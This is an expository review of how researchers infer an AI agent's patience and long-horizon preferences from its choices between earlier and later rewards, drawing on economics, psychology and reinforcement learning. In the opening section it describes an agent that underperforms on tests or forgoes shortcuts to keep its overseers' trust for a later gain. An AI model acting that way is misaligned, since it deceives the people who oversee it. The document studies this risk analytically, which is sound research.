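# Inferring the long-horizon preferences of AI agents from their choices between now and later

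## How choices between now and later are measured

An intertemporal choice is a choice between outcomes that arrive at different times. A worker who pays into a pension makes one, and so does a bird that buries a seed for the winter instead of eating it. In *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) date the study of these choices to 1834, when the Scottish economist John Rae argued that some nations grow richer than others because they are more willing to save. Psychologists and biologists later ran experiments on people, pigeons, rats and apes. Computer scientists now study the same choices in artificial agents, which are programs that pursue a task by choosing one action after another.

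Suppose that such an agent turns down an early gain and waits for a larger one. It may value the future highly, but it may also expect the early gain to fall through, or be repeating a pattern of answers that it picked up from human text. The difference matters for safety because an agent that wants something after its task has a reason to accept losses during the task, which an agent with no interest beyond the task lacks. It might pass up a profitable shortcut, or score worse on a test than it could, if that kept its overseers' trust and so preserved its chance of a later gain. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar contrast between the risks of a myopic system, which looks only a short way ahead, and those of a system able to scheme over long horizons.

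### Two options and an indifference point

The standard test offers a choice between a small reward soon (the smaller-sooner option) and a bigger reward after a delay (the larger-later option). A single choice doesn't show how strong the preference is, because someone who prefers $125 in a year to $100 now might also have accepted $105, or might have refused $124. Experimenters therefore adjust one option until the subject chooses each equally often, and they call that pair the indifference point.

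*Intertemporal Choice* (Stevens, 2010) describes the procedure for animals. The animal first chooses between two pieces of food and six, with no delay on either. If it takes the six, the experimenter delays them by a second, then by another, until the animal picks the two immediate pieces half of the time. The final delay is how long the animal will wait for three times as much food. With people, researchers can use a list of questions instead. In *Time Consistency*, Halevy (2015) had students choose line by line between $100 at once and sums from $99 to $110 a week later, and recorded the line at which each student switched. He paid some of them what they had chosen on a randomly drawn line, so careless answers could cost them money.

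Preferences measured this way are called revealed preferences because the experimenter infers them from what the subject chooses, whatever it says it wants. The method requires no theory of the subject's mind, so it carries over easily from students to pigeons and software. But as Halevy points out, many cognitive processes can produce the same choices, and the choices alone do not show which one did.

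### Discount functions

A discount function gives the weight that an agent puts on an outcome as a function of its delay. Take a person who is indifferent between $100 now and $125 in a year. For this person a dollar in a year weighs as much as 100/125, or 0.8, of a dollar now. The 0.8 is the discount factor, the weight kept per period of delay. The discount rate is the extra return that makes waiting just worthwhile, here 25% a year, and the two are tied by

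factor = 1 / (1 + rate).

The meaning of "discount rate" differs enough between fields to mislead readers. Stevens uses "rate" for the share of value lost per period, which would be 20% in this example. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) uses "discount rate" for the discount factor itself.

Exponential discounting applies the same factor in every period. At 0.8 a year, an outcome two years away keeps 0.64 of its weight and an outcome ten years away about 0.11. Paul Samuelson put this assumption into the discounted-utility model of 1937, in which the value of a plan is the sum

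U = u(c₀) + δu(c₁) + δ²u(c₂) + …

where u(c) is the utility of what the person consumes in a period and δ is the discount factor. Samuelson himself called the assumption arbitrary. Economists adopted the model almost at once all the same, and Frederick and colleagues put this down to its simplicity and its likeness to the formula for compound interest.

Hyperbolic discounting is steep for short delays and flatter for long ones. Its usual form gives an outcome at delay t the weight 1/(1 + kt), where a larger k means steeper discounting. With k = 0.01 a day, the first year of delay removes 78% of an outcome's value, and the second year removes 44% of what is left.

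The two functions cannot be distinguished from a single indifference point. Suppose the animal in the feeding experiment is indifferent when the six pieces come after 10 seconds. A hyperbolic function with k = 0.2 per second fits this exactly, and so does an exponential function with a discount factor of about 0.9 per second. But the functions differ at 20 seconds, when six pieces are worth 1.2 immediate pieces under the hyperbolic function and 0.67 under the exponential one. Experimenters therefore collect several indifference points and fit a curve through them.

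Curves fitted to human answers usually show a discount rate that falls as the delay grows. In 1981 the economist Richard Thaler asked people how much they would need in a month, a year or ten years to match $15 now. The median answers were $20, $50 and $100, which Frederick and colleagues convert into average annual rates of 345%, 120% and 19%. (These rates compound continuously. Under the simpler definition above, the one-year rate would be 233%.) Part of the fall may come from how experimenters divide the delay. Daniel Read measured discounting over 24 months and over each of the three eight-month periods within them. The rates for the three periods were roughly equal, but compounded they implied more discounting than the full 24 months did. No discount function produces that result. People seem to discount more when a delay is divided into parts, so comparing short delays with long ones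 can show a falling rate even when the rate doesn't depend on how far off the period is.

A discount function applies to the value of outcomes, and dollars are only a proxy for value. If the value of money to a person grows as the square root of the sum, indifference between $100 now and $125 in a year implies a discount factor of 0.89 and a rate of about 12%, half the figure computed above. Beliefs also affect these choices. Frederick and colleagues reserve "time preference" for a preference for immediate over delayed utility, and use "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a later consequence, including doubt that it will arrive. Someone with no time preference who thinks that one in five such promises will fail would also be indifferent between $100 now and $125 in a year.

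### Reversals and time consistency

The shape of the discount function affects planning. An agent that discounts hyperbolically with k = 0.01 a day, offered $100 now or $120 in 30 days, takes the $100, because it values the later sum at only 120/1.3 = $92.31. If both delays are a year longer, the agent prefers the $120, because it values the $100 at 100/4.65 = $21.51 and the $120 at 120/4.95 = $24.24.

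| | Smaller-sooner: $100 | Larger-later: $120 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delays of 0 and 30 days | 100 | 92.3 | $100 |
| Delays of 365 and 395 days | 21.5 | 24.2 | $120 |

When the $100 is a year away, the agent prefers to wait the extra 30 days. If it keeps discounting the same way as the year passes, it will switch to the $100 once that payment is less than 50 days away. At 50 days, both sums are worth $66.7 to the agent. An exponential discounter cannot reverse its preference this way, because the added year multiplies both values by the same number.

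An exponential discounter is time-consistent, meaning that it keeps the same ranking of future outcomes as time passes. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked when a person who is free to reconsider a plan will still carry it out, and proved that this requires an exponential discount function. With such a function, a person weighs 1957 against 1958 the same way in 1956 as in 1957, and so makes the same decision about dividing consumption between those two years on either date. With any other function, the agent will generally abandon its original plan, whether it foresees this (economists call such an agent sophisticated) or does not (naive).

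Strotz's theorem covers agents whose weights depend only on the delay. His own example of a weight that depends on the date is champagne on a birthday, where the weight need not change as the day approaches. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, extended the analysis to artificial agents whose discounting may change with age. They found that an agent keeps to its plans in every environment if and only if the weights it uses later are proportional to the weights it first gave the same dates. An agent that gives full weight to everything before a fixed date and none to anything afterwards meets this condition, although its discounting is not exponential. Consistent behaviour is therefore weak evidence about the form of an agent's discounting unless the observer knows that the agent gives no date special weight.

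The table compares two answers that an agent might give on the same day. Halevy shows that a reversal between them implies a later change of mind only if the agent's preferences are time invariant, meaning that it judges payments by their distance from the present in the same way at every date. He gave his students the choices again after four or five weeks, and about half of those whose choices proved inconsistent over time had shown no reversal on the first day. Asking a language model both questions in one session therefore tests only for a same-day reversal.

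### Rewards, policies and episodes

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. A reward function assigns a number to each step, given the situation and the action taken. Designers write reward functions to train agents, and observers who want to describe what an existing agent values look for a reward function that would explain its behaviour. Observers directly see the agent's policy, the rule that links each situation to an action. An episode is the stretch of activity over which training rewards the system, such as one game or one programming task.

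In an example from Skalse and Abate, an agent can buy a gym membership (reward −1), then exercise (−16), then enjoy the benefits (30). At either of the first two steps it can go home instead (0), which ends the episode. The agent discounts hyperbolically, with weights 1, 1/2 and 1/3 for the present step and the next two. At the start, the full plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, which is better than going home, so the agent buys the membership. One step later, the exercise has weight 1 and the benefits have weight 1/2, so continuing is worth −16 + 15 = −1 and the agent goes home. An observer who assumed the agent discounted exponentially would have to conclude that it likes owning a membership or likes going home from a gym.

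Training algorithms usually include a discount factor, γ, which designers set to control how much later rewards count in training. The finished system may weigh later outcomes differently, and only evidence about that system can show how it does.

### Discount rate, reach and capability

The discount rate measures how steeply the weight of outcomes falls with delay. It differs from the reach of an agent's concern, the furthest point at which outcomes matter to the agent at all, though the two are easily confused. Skalse and Abate define a "bounded planning" function, which gives full weight to everything up to step n and none to anything later. With n = 10, an agent would give up one coin now for slightly more than one coin at step 10, but not for a million coins at step 11. An experimenter who tested only delays of up to ten steps would find the agent perfectly patient. The person with a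 yearly factor of 0.8 seems impatient by comparison, but gives some weight to outcomes at any delay. To that person, $10 million in fifty years is worth about $143 today, so they would give up $100 now to get it.

An agent can have a reason to accept losses for something after its task only if its reach, meaning how far ahead it cares about outcomes, extends past the end of the task. Its discount rate determines how large the later reward must be to justify the loss. Suppose the later reward is 100 steps ahead, after the task ends, and the agent must give up 10 units of reward now to get it. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the sacrifice is worthwhile if the later reward is more than about 27 units. With a factor of 0.95, the later reward must be more than about 1,690 units. An agent whose concern stops at the end of the task would not make the sacrifice for a later reward of any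 size.

However, an agent that keeps waiting for a larger reward may still care only about the near future. Lattimore and Hutter describe an environment in which an agent can stop at any step and collect a reward that grows the longer it waits, from 2/3 at the second step to 3/4 at the third and so on towards 1. One of their agents cares only about the present step and the next. At every step it sees that the next one offers more and plans to stop there, so it waits forever and collects nothing. An exponential discounter does eventually stop, at the third step if its discount factor is 0.9. Judged by how long it refuses early rewards, the first agent would seem as far-sighted as possible, although it gives no weight to anything more than one step ahead. Many game-playing programs also search only a fixed number of moves ahead, but Lattimore and Hutter think that serious failures of this kind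 are rare in practice because few games have rewards arranged in this way.

An agent's capability, meaning how long a task it can carry out, is separate from how far ahead its preferences reach. A highly capable agent may care about nothing beyond the end of its task, and a weak one may want something years away. The research organisation METR measures capability as a "time horizon". In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the 50% time horizon is the length of task at which an agent is predicted to succeed half of the time, with length measured by how long a human expert needs. METR estimates it from more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The time horizon is a measure of task difficulty, not of how long the agent runs, and agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Since May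 2026 METR has warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The title of its November update describes the trend since then: *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

The phrase "time horizon" makes it easy to confuse a deadline set in the question with an agent's own long-term preferences. Rios-Sialer and colleagues use it to mean the future moment at which an agent's results will be judged, such as a deadline five years away in an investment problem. A user can set that moment in one sentence of instructions, and a model that takes that deadline into account is using the horizon given in the question.

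## Patience, self-control and other reasons to wait

An agent may choose a larger, later reward because it is patient, meaning it gives later outcomes nearly as much weight as present ones. It may also make that choice through self-control, by sticking to a far-sighted plan despite a present preference or impulse to abandon it. A patient agent doesn't need self-control to wait, because it already prefers waiting when it makes the choice.

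An agent that chooses the later reward once may be showing patience or self-control, and an observer should expect different behavior from it in each case. Patience ought to show in any choice between now and later, including choices the agent never planned for. Self-control protects plans the agent has already made, so it may be absent when a new opportunity comes up.

### Four agents at the gym

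In Skalse and Abate's gym example, buying a membership is worth −1, exercising −16, enjoying the benefits 30, and going home 0. The hyperbolic agent values the full plan at 1 before it buys the membership, but afterwards it values continuing at −1 and so prefers to go home. The discount function does not determine which of these conflicting preferences the agent acts on, and Skalse and Abate define three policies that resolve the conflict differently.

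A resolute agent keeps to the ranking it had at the start. After buying the membership, it still weights the exercise by 1/2 and the benefits by 1/3, so continuing is worth −8 + 10 = 2 and it exercises. At each step, a naive agent picks the plan that is best by its present weights and takes the first action, without considering that it may later change its mind. It buys the membership, goes home, and ends up with −1. A sophisticated agent predicts its own later choices and plans around them. It foresees that if it bought the membership it would go home anyway and lose 1, so it goes home straight away.

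A patient agent that discounts exponentially with a factor of 0.9 per step behaves exactly like the resolute agent, but does not need resolve. It values the plan at −1 − 14.4 + 24.3 = 8.9 at the start, and values continuing at −16 + 27 = 11 after the purchase. It therefore buys and exercises because it prefers to do so at both steps. Skalse and Abate prove that under exponential discounting the resolute, naive and sophisticated policies all coincide with the ordinary optimal policy.

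Varying the benefits at the start does not identify the type of agent either. The patient agent stops buying the membership when the benefits fall below about 19, and the resolute agent when they fall below 27, but an exponential discounter with a factor of 0.65 also stops at 27. Similarly, the sophisticated agent and an exponential discounter with a factor of 0.5 both go home at once. The discounter does so because it values the plan at −1.5, whereas the sophisticated agent wants the plan but does not expect to carry it out.

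### Commitment as a test

The example suggests two tests that would separate these agents. They are illustrations worked out from the numbers above, not published experiments.

One test is to offer the agent commitment, a way to remove its own later options so that it keeps to a plan. Suppose the gym sells a contract that takes away the option of going home after the purchase. With the contract, the sophisticated agent can count on the full plan, which it values at 1. Without it, the agent gets 0, so it would pay up to 1. The patient and resolute agents would pay nothing, because they will exercise anyway. The naive agent would also pay nothing, because it wrongly expects to exercise. The exponential discounter with a factor of 0.5 would refuse too, which distinguishes it from the sophisticated agent.

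An agent's refusal to buy commitment is weaker evidence about its self-control than a purchase, because the agent may want a different form of commitment. In *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices*, Heidhues and Strack (2019) studied an agent that gives extra weight to the present and must decide when to complete a task whose cost or benefit varies randomly from day to day. They proved that if every day's payoff comes from the same distribution, such an agent never wants an earlier deadline, even if it foresees its own lack of self-control. If the task is a chore, the agent can skip it today and tomorrow face the same problem it would have faced today under the shorter deadline, but with the costs a day further off. In another example, however, an agent would agree to pay a tax on completing a task, because the tax would keep it from settling too early for a poor payoff. An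 experimenter who offered only deadlines would miss this agent's self-control problem.

Putting a task off until the last day does not reveal a lack of self-control either. Suppose a chore takes either 2 or 10 units of effort each day, with equal odds, and the agent has three days to do it. An agent with no time preference waits for a day when the chore takes 2 units, but does it on the third day regardless. If the chore is still undone, the agent has a 50% chance of doing it on each of the first two days and always does it on the third. Heidhues and Strack show that if an observer cannot see the payoffs, any pattern in which the chance of completing an unfinished task never falls as the deadline approaches could come from a time-consistent agent.

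An agent can also commit itself by taking a detour. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, describe a character who wants to eat at a vegetarian café when the shortest route runs past a doughnut shop. A naive agent takes the shortest route and ends up with doughnuts, while a sophisticated agent avoids the temptation by going the long way round. When people were asked to explain such paths without knowing how well informed the character was, they cited false beliefs or plain preferences more often than temptation. For example, the character might have taken the long way to reach a noodle shop, not knowing it was closed. In another experiment, people knew that the character had accurate information. They had also seen two earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café. These people rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding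 it, as the most plausible explanation. A detour is therefore evidence of self-control only if the observer has independent evidence of what the agent knows and likes.

### Starting a copy halfway

The other test starts an agent in the middle of the plan, with no memory of having made it. Researchers can do this with AI agents because they can start a copy at any point in a task. They can't do the same with a person, for example by putting someone in a gym with a membership but no memory of planning to use it.

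Suppose a copy of each agent starts just after the purchase, with no record of what came before. The patient agent's copy still values exercise at 11 and exercises. The resolute agent's copy has no earlier ranking to follow, so it applies its weights from the present step, values exercise at −1, and goes home. If the experimenter gives it a record of the purchase and the plan, it exercises, because under Skalse and Abate's definition a resolute agent's action can depend on how much time has passed. A record changes nothing for the naive and sophisticated agents, because their preferences do not depend on the past.

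| Agent | Behaviour from the start | Most it would pay for the contract | Copy after the purchase, no record | Copy after the purchase, with a record of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient (factor 0.9) | Buys, exercises | 0 | Exercises | Exercises |
| Resolute | Buys, exercises | 0 | Goes home | Exercises |
| Naive | Buys, goes home | 0 | Goes home | Goes home |
| Sophisticated | Goes home | 1 | Goes home | Goes home |

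For a language model agent, the record is text that the model reads before it acts, and this text can influence its choice for reasons unrelated to resolve. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) put models in charge of a simulated stock portfolio with instructions to maximise profit, while messages in the simulation pressed them to cut emissions instead. Every model they tested except the older GPT-4o-mini held to the profit goal for 30 steps, apart from minor fluctuations. The researchers then had the other models take over from a GPT-4o-mini run that had drifted from the goal. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the profit goal. A model's own record can have a similar effect. After 15 steps of pursuing profit, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing it even though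 the researchers had rewritten the instructions to favour low emissions.

A model's earlier answers can affect its later ones in the same conversation. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave seven models a standard questionnaire of 27 choices between money today and more money later, and used it to estimate the hyperbolic discounting parameter k. A sentence telling the model to imagine itself under pressure raised k 2.8-fold in a fresh conversation. When the same sentence followed a first round of answers in the same conversation, k rose 12.6-fold over that first round. They conclude that models treat a repeated question as a request for a different answer, and that this, rather than a loss of self-control, explains most of the larger effect.

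A copy that exercises only when it has a record may therefore be resolute, or may just be continuing the story in the record. To find out, experimenters could compare how copies behave with different records. One record would describe the copy's own plan to exercise, but also other members who bought memberships and went home. A resolute agent would still exercise, whereas an agent that imitates the behaviour in its record would be more likely to go home.

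### Two systems and the meaning of temptation

The resolute agent keeps to its plan without effort, which is hard to reconcile with what people report about dieting or giving up smoking. Psychologists often describe self-control as a contest between a fast, automatic system 1 and a slower, deliberate system 2. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (Peysakhovich, 2019) presents a model in which the far-sighted system 2 makes the choice but incurs a penalty whenever it overrules the short-sighted system 1.

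In his example, an agent chooses between a doughnut and a kale smoothie. System 1 values the doughnut at 1 and the smoothie at 0. System 2, which takes the diet into account, values the doughnut at −1 and the smoothie at 1. Overruling system 1 carries a penalty of ψ times the value that system 1 loses. If the agent is choosing a snack to eat now, system 2 values the doughnut at −1 and the smoothie at 1 − ψ after the penalty, so the agent chooses the smoothie if ψ is at most 2. If the agent is choosing today what to eat tomorrow, system 1 discounts by γ₁ and system 2 by a larger factor, γ₂, so the agent chooses the smoothie if ψ is at most 2γ₂/γ₁.

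With γ₁ = 0.5, γ₂ = 0.9 and ψ = 3, kale today is worth 1 − 3 = −2 and the doughnut −1, so the agent eats the doughnut. Kale tomorrow is worth 0.9 − 1.5 = −0.6 and the doughnut −0.9, so the agent orders kale for tomorrow. Its preference reverses like a hyperbolic discounter's, although both of its systems discount exponentially.

In this model, an agent can want commitment even when its self-control succeeds. An agent with ψ = 1 eats the kale, but it gets only 1 − 1 = 0 from doing so with the doughnut in reach, compared with 1 if the doughnut were taken away. Leaving aside any effort or resources needed to arrange this, the agent has reason to give something up to have the doughnut removed, even though it would have resisted it anyway. Neither the patient nor the resolute agent at the gym has such a reason.

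Peysakhovich shows that inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, can go badly wrong if it treats an agent with a system 1 and a system 2 as a single rational actor. Changes based on the inferred rewards can even leave the agent worse off. His correction assumes that system 2's values are the agent's real ones. That may be reasonable for a dieter, but it would need justification for an AI system.

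It is unclear what would count as temptation in an AI system. Ozer and Nti use "functional self-control" to mean behaviour that matches the human pattern on the same instruments, without claiming that a model feels anything. They point out that a model may take the same shortcut as a tempted person simply because the shortcut serves its objective. The two-system model has a stricter standard, under which an agent would need two evaluations that rank the options differently. The short-sighted one would have to gain influence as the reward comes near, and the agent would have to give something up to overrule it.

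One candidate for such a pair is what a language model does immediately and what it does after reasoning. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the open model gpt-oss-20b walk through a grid to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, choosing a move both before and after reasoning at each step. They estimated the model's beliefs about its position and the values it placed on nearby positions, then calculated how much value each move lost relative to the best available one. The average loss was 0.47 before reasoning and 0.27 after. The reasoning text strongly affected which move the model chose. When the researchers joined the description of one situation to reasoning from another, the model gave a probability of 60% to 67% to the move that suited the transplanted reasoning, and only 13% to 17% to the move it had originally made in the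 situation described.

These results show that immediate and considered choices can differ, but not that the immediate ones come from a short-sighted preference. The grid offered no early reward to compete with the goal, so a poor first move may simply result from too little computation. The estimated values are also unreliable for judging immediate moves. In new situations, they predicted 29% of the moves made before reasoning and 45% of those made after it, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four directions.

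A second candidate is the "knowing-doing gap", in which a model works out the right action and then takes another. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) studied this gap in Google's Gemma 2 models, which are small by current standards. The models had to maximise their total payoff over 50 steps by choosing among buttons with unknown average payoffs. Their reasoning was correct 87% of the time, but in 64% of those cases they pressed the button with the best payoff so far instead of the one their reasoning had identified.

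This looks more like temptation, because the models choose a known reward over something that would benefit them later. But steep discounting would produce the same choices. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, give a formula that we can apply to a new example. One button always gives a reward of 0.5, and another gives either 1 every time or 0 every time, with a 20% chance of being the good one. Pressing the unknown button once yields 0.3 less on average than pressing the known one, but if it turns out to be good, the agent can press it at every later step. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 tries the unknown button, and one with a factor of 0.5 does not. The Gemma models' own reasoning had already identified the better choice, which favours a gap between knowledge and action. To show temptation, an experimenter would also have to delay the early reward and find that the gap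 shrinks.

### Doubt, changing needs and growing rewards

The explanations so far involve how an agent weighs time or handles a conflict between its present and later preferences, but a choice may instead reflect doubt about whether a reward will arrive. Doubt about the later reward can look like discounting, as noted earlier, because 12 later at 80% odds is worth only 9.6, less than 10 now. Doubt about the early reward can make an agent wait. If the early reward is 12 but has only a 75% chance of arriving, an agent with no special preference for later rewards will still prefer a certain 10 later. Likewise, an AI agent may pass up a shortcut because it thinks the shortcut won't work.

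Doubt about whether a promise will be kept can even produce a hyperbolic discount curve. Suppose half of all promises are reliable and the other half have a 50% chance of failing on each day. A promise of unknown type has a 75% chance of surviving one day, 62.5% of surviving two and 56.25% of surviving three. The first day of delay removes 25% of the expected value, the second removes 17% of what remains and the third removes 10% of what remains after that. Tannira and Bettencourt show that one particular spread of possible failure rates, with mean h, gives a reward delayed by time t exactly the hyperbolic weight 1/(1 + ht).

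An agent with these doubts prefers 10 now to 12 tomorrow (worth 9), but prefers 12 in three days (6.75) to 10 in two days (6.25). If it learns after two days that the promise still stands, it will still choose to wait for the 12, unlike a hyperbolic discounter. By then it thinks the promise is 80% likely to be the reliable kind and 90% likely to survive another day, so waiting is worth 10.8. Experimenters can therefore distinguish doubt from hyperbolic discounting by repeating the question later and confirming that both rewards are still on offer. They can also change how trustworthy the promise is. Ozer and Nti cite an experiment by Kidd and colleagues (2013), in which children waited longer for a second treat partly because they trusted the experimenter to bring it.

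The value of money to an agent also depends on how much it already has. Suppose an agent values its wealth at the square root of the sum, has 100 now and expects to have 400 next year. An extra 10 now would raise that value by 0.49, while an extra 12 next year would raise it by only 0.30. The agent would take the 10 even if it had no time preference, and would need almost 20 next year to wait. If it expected to be poorer next year, it would wait for much less. Tannira and Bettencourt add that an agent close to the minimum it needs to survive can give up almost nothing, so standard measures would give it a very high discount rate whatever its time preference. An AI agent near the end of its computing budget might look impatient for the same reason.

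Tannira and Bettencourt cover these cases with a single rule, which is to wait as long as the reward's growth rate exceeds the discount rate. If a reward grows by one unit a day, its growth rate is 1/20 on day 20, so an agent with a discount rate of 5% a day collects it then. So does an agent with no time preference that faces a 5% daily risk of losing the reward. The rule depends only on the difference between the two rates, so slower reward growth has the same effect on behaviour as steeper discounting. In their model of retirement, people with the same discount rate at every age stop work at different ages, from 62 to 67, only because their wages rise at different ages. An observer therefore needs to know what an agent expected to gain by waiting to infer its patience from the decision to wait.

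### Poor foresight

An agent may also have trouble judging what a later outcome will be worth. Gabaix and Laibson (2022), in *Myopia and Discounting*, show that poor forecasts alone can make a perfectly patient agent look like a hyperbolic discounter. Their agent estimates the value of a future event by imagining it. The result is a signal s, equal to the true value u plus random noise, and the variance of the noise grows in proportion to the delay. The agent also knows that events of this kind have an average value μ. Because the signal is noisy, the best forecast lies somewhere between the signal and the average:

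forecast = μ + D(t)(s − μ), with D(t) = 1/(1 + αt).

α is the variance of the noise for one period of delay divided by the variance of true values among such events. If μ is zero, the average forecast is u/(1 + αt), which is the hyperbolic formula with α in place of k. Gabaix and Laibson prove that a researcher who fitted a standard discounting model to these choices would recover D(t) as the agent's discount function, even though the agent does not discount.

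They illustrate this with a driver who sees a pothole ahead. Steering around it has a utility of −2. Hitting it will have a utility of −4, but for most potholes the figure is about −1, and the driver's view from a distance is so noisy that D is only 0.1. The average forecast is −1 + 0.1 × (−4 + 1) = −1.3, which is better than −2, so the typical driver stays on course and hits the pothole. The driver does this because the forecast is noisy, not because they care less about a jolt that is a few seconds away.

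The same agent reverses its choices. Let α be 0.1 a day, and suppose the agent chooses between a reward truly worth 10 and one truly worth 15 that comes ten days later. If the first is available now, the forecast for the second averages 15/2 = 7.5, and the agent usually takes the 10. If both are 30 days further off, the forecasts average 10/4 = 2.5 and 15/5 = 3, and the agent usually prefers to wait for the 15. As the 30 days pass, it sees the nearer reward more clearly and switches to it.

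Yet this agent does not want commitment, because it will know more when the time comes and giving up options now could only hurt it. A naive hyperbolic discounter also refuses to pay for commitment, but because it expects to follow its plan. The contract test therefore cannot distinguish poor foresight from naivety. This matters for people too, since most experiments find only weak demand for commitment and little or no willingness to pay for it, as Gabaix and Laibson note.

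Better information can separate these explanations. If poor foresight is the cause, an agent should wait more often when it knows the domain well, has time to think, or learns more about the later reward. Gabaix and Laibson cite a study in which monkeys discounted by about 10% per second in an abstract task but very little in a foraging task with the same timing. They also cite evidence that people choose less patiently when a second task occupies their minds. This is weaker evidence for poor foresight, because distraction could equally weaken system 2's control over system 1. A better test changes only what the agent knows about the later reward. In one such case, older workers learned how much their US Social Security payments would grow if they retired later, and their labour supply rose by four percentage points over the following year.

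The hyperbolic shape depends on the variance of the noise growing in proportion to the delay. If it grew exponentially, the same agent would seem to discount exponentially, though Gabaix and Laibson consider that unlikely. The hyperbolic shape also requires the average value μ to be near zero. When it is not, the model makes a prediction that ordinary discounting cannot match. Suppose events of a certain kind are worth 1 on average, and one of them is worth 0.5. With α = 0.1 a day, the agent's average forecast for this event is 0.5 if it happens now and 0.75 if it is ten days away. The agent overrates below-average outcomes when they are delayed, so it may wait for a later reward that is worth less than it expects.

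If this account applies to AI agents, a new model that forecasts better than its predecessor will seem more patient, even if the two value the future equally. The table lists other behaviour that would help distinguish the explanations.

| Explanation | How it leads an agent to wait | Further behaviour it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Patience | The later reward is worth more by the agent's present weights | Waits in unplanned choices too; a copy started midway also waits; pays nothing for commitment |
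| Resolve | The agent keeps to the ranking it made at the start | A copy without a record of the plan takes the early reward; pays nothing for commitment |
| Foreseen loss of self-control | The agent has removed the early option in advance | Pays for contracts or takes detours; turns the plan down if it cannot bind itself |
| Costly control | A far-sighted system overrules a short-sighted one | May pay to remove a temptation it would resist anyway; gives in when control becomes more costly |
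| Doubt | The agent expects the early reward to fall through | Changes its choice when both rewards are guaranteed |
| Changing needs | The agent expects to need the reward more later | Changes its choice with its present holdings and expected income |
| Growing reward | The reward grows faster than the agent discounts | Stops waiting when growth slows, with no change in its preferences |
| Poor foresight | The agent overrates the later reward | Changes its choice with experience, time to think or facts about the reward; pays nothing for commitment |
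| Imitation | The agent continues a pattern in the text it has read | Follows the record it receives, even if another agent produced it |

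## What choices can reveal in principle

An experimenter could measure every one of an agent's choice probabilities exactly and still not know how much the agent cares about the future, because several explanations can predict the same choices. Economists call this an identification problem. Even unlimited data of the same kind would not show which explanation is right, so the experimenter needs a different kind of data or an extra assumption.

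### Why choices alone do not fix the discount factor

Consider an agent that can take an early reward or wait. Sometimes it takes the reward and sometimes it waits, because small influences that the observer cannot see also affect its choice. Economists usually assume that these influences follow a known distribution (the type 1 extreme value distribution), which leads to a simple rule. If p is the probability of taking the early reward, then

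ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − δF.

The left side is the log-odds of taking the early reward. On the right, a is how much more the early reward is worth at present than waiting, F is the future value the agent gives up by taking it, and δ is the discount factor.

Suppose the agent takes the early reward 62% of the time (log-odds of 0.5), and the observer knows that F is 2. An agent with δ = 0.9 and a = 2.3 would behave this way, as would one with δ = 0.5 and a = 1.5, or one with δ = 0 and a = 0.5, which has no interest in the future. Any discount factor fits if the observer sets the present value to a = 0.5 + 2δ.

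John Rust (1994) and Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar (2002) proved that the problem persists in richer settings, where an agent chooses repeatedly among many options and its choices affect its later situation. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2019) restates the result for an observer who knows how often the agent chooses each option in every situation, and how likely each choice is to lead to each later situation. Because choices reveal only differences in utility, the observer also sets the utility of one option, the reference option, to zero. Then for every discount factor from 0 up to but not including 1, exactly one set of utilities for the other options reproduces all the choices.

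The proof follows the same steps as the small example. The choice probabilities give the difference in total value between the options. The assumed discount factor determines how much of that difference comes from the future, and the rest must be present utility. Researchers often work around the problem by assuming a plausible factor, such as 0.95.

### Changing the future while the present stays fixed

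If F rises from 2 to 3 while the early reward and everything else about the present stay the same, the three agents from the example no longer behave alike.

| Discount factor δ | Present value a | Takes early reward when F = 2 | Takes early reward when F = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 62% | 62% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 62% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 2.3 | 62% | 40% |

The log-odds fall by the discount factor, δ, for each one-unit increase in F. If a one-unit increase lowers them from 0.5 to −0.4, then δ is 0.9, whatever the value of a. This calculation assumes that something affects the agent's future prospects without affecting its present utility, which is called an exclusion restriction.

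Abbring and Daljord describe several studies that use this idea. Under one US drug insurance scheme, patients paid 25% of the cost of further prescriptions while their spending for the year was between $275 and $2,510, and the full cost between $2,510 and $5,726. A patient who considers only the present buys as usual until the price goes up, while one who looks ahead starts to cut back when close to the $2,510 threshold late in the year. Since a prescription costs the patient the same at $1,000 of spending as at $2,400, a difference in purchases between those two points suggests concern for the future. The difference could also have another cause, for example if patients who have already spent $2,400 are sicker and need the next prescription more.

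The two-option example is easier than real cases because the observer already knows F, which an observer normally has to infer from the agent's later choices. An agent that will pick the reference option 90% of the time gains little from having other options. Under the assumption about unseen influences, the gain is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. If the agent will pick the reference option half the time, the gain is about 0.69. But these gains are relative to the value of the reference option, which depends on still later periods and therefore on the discount factor the observer wants to find.

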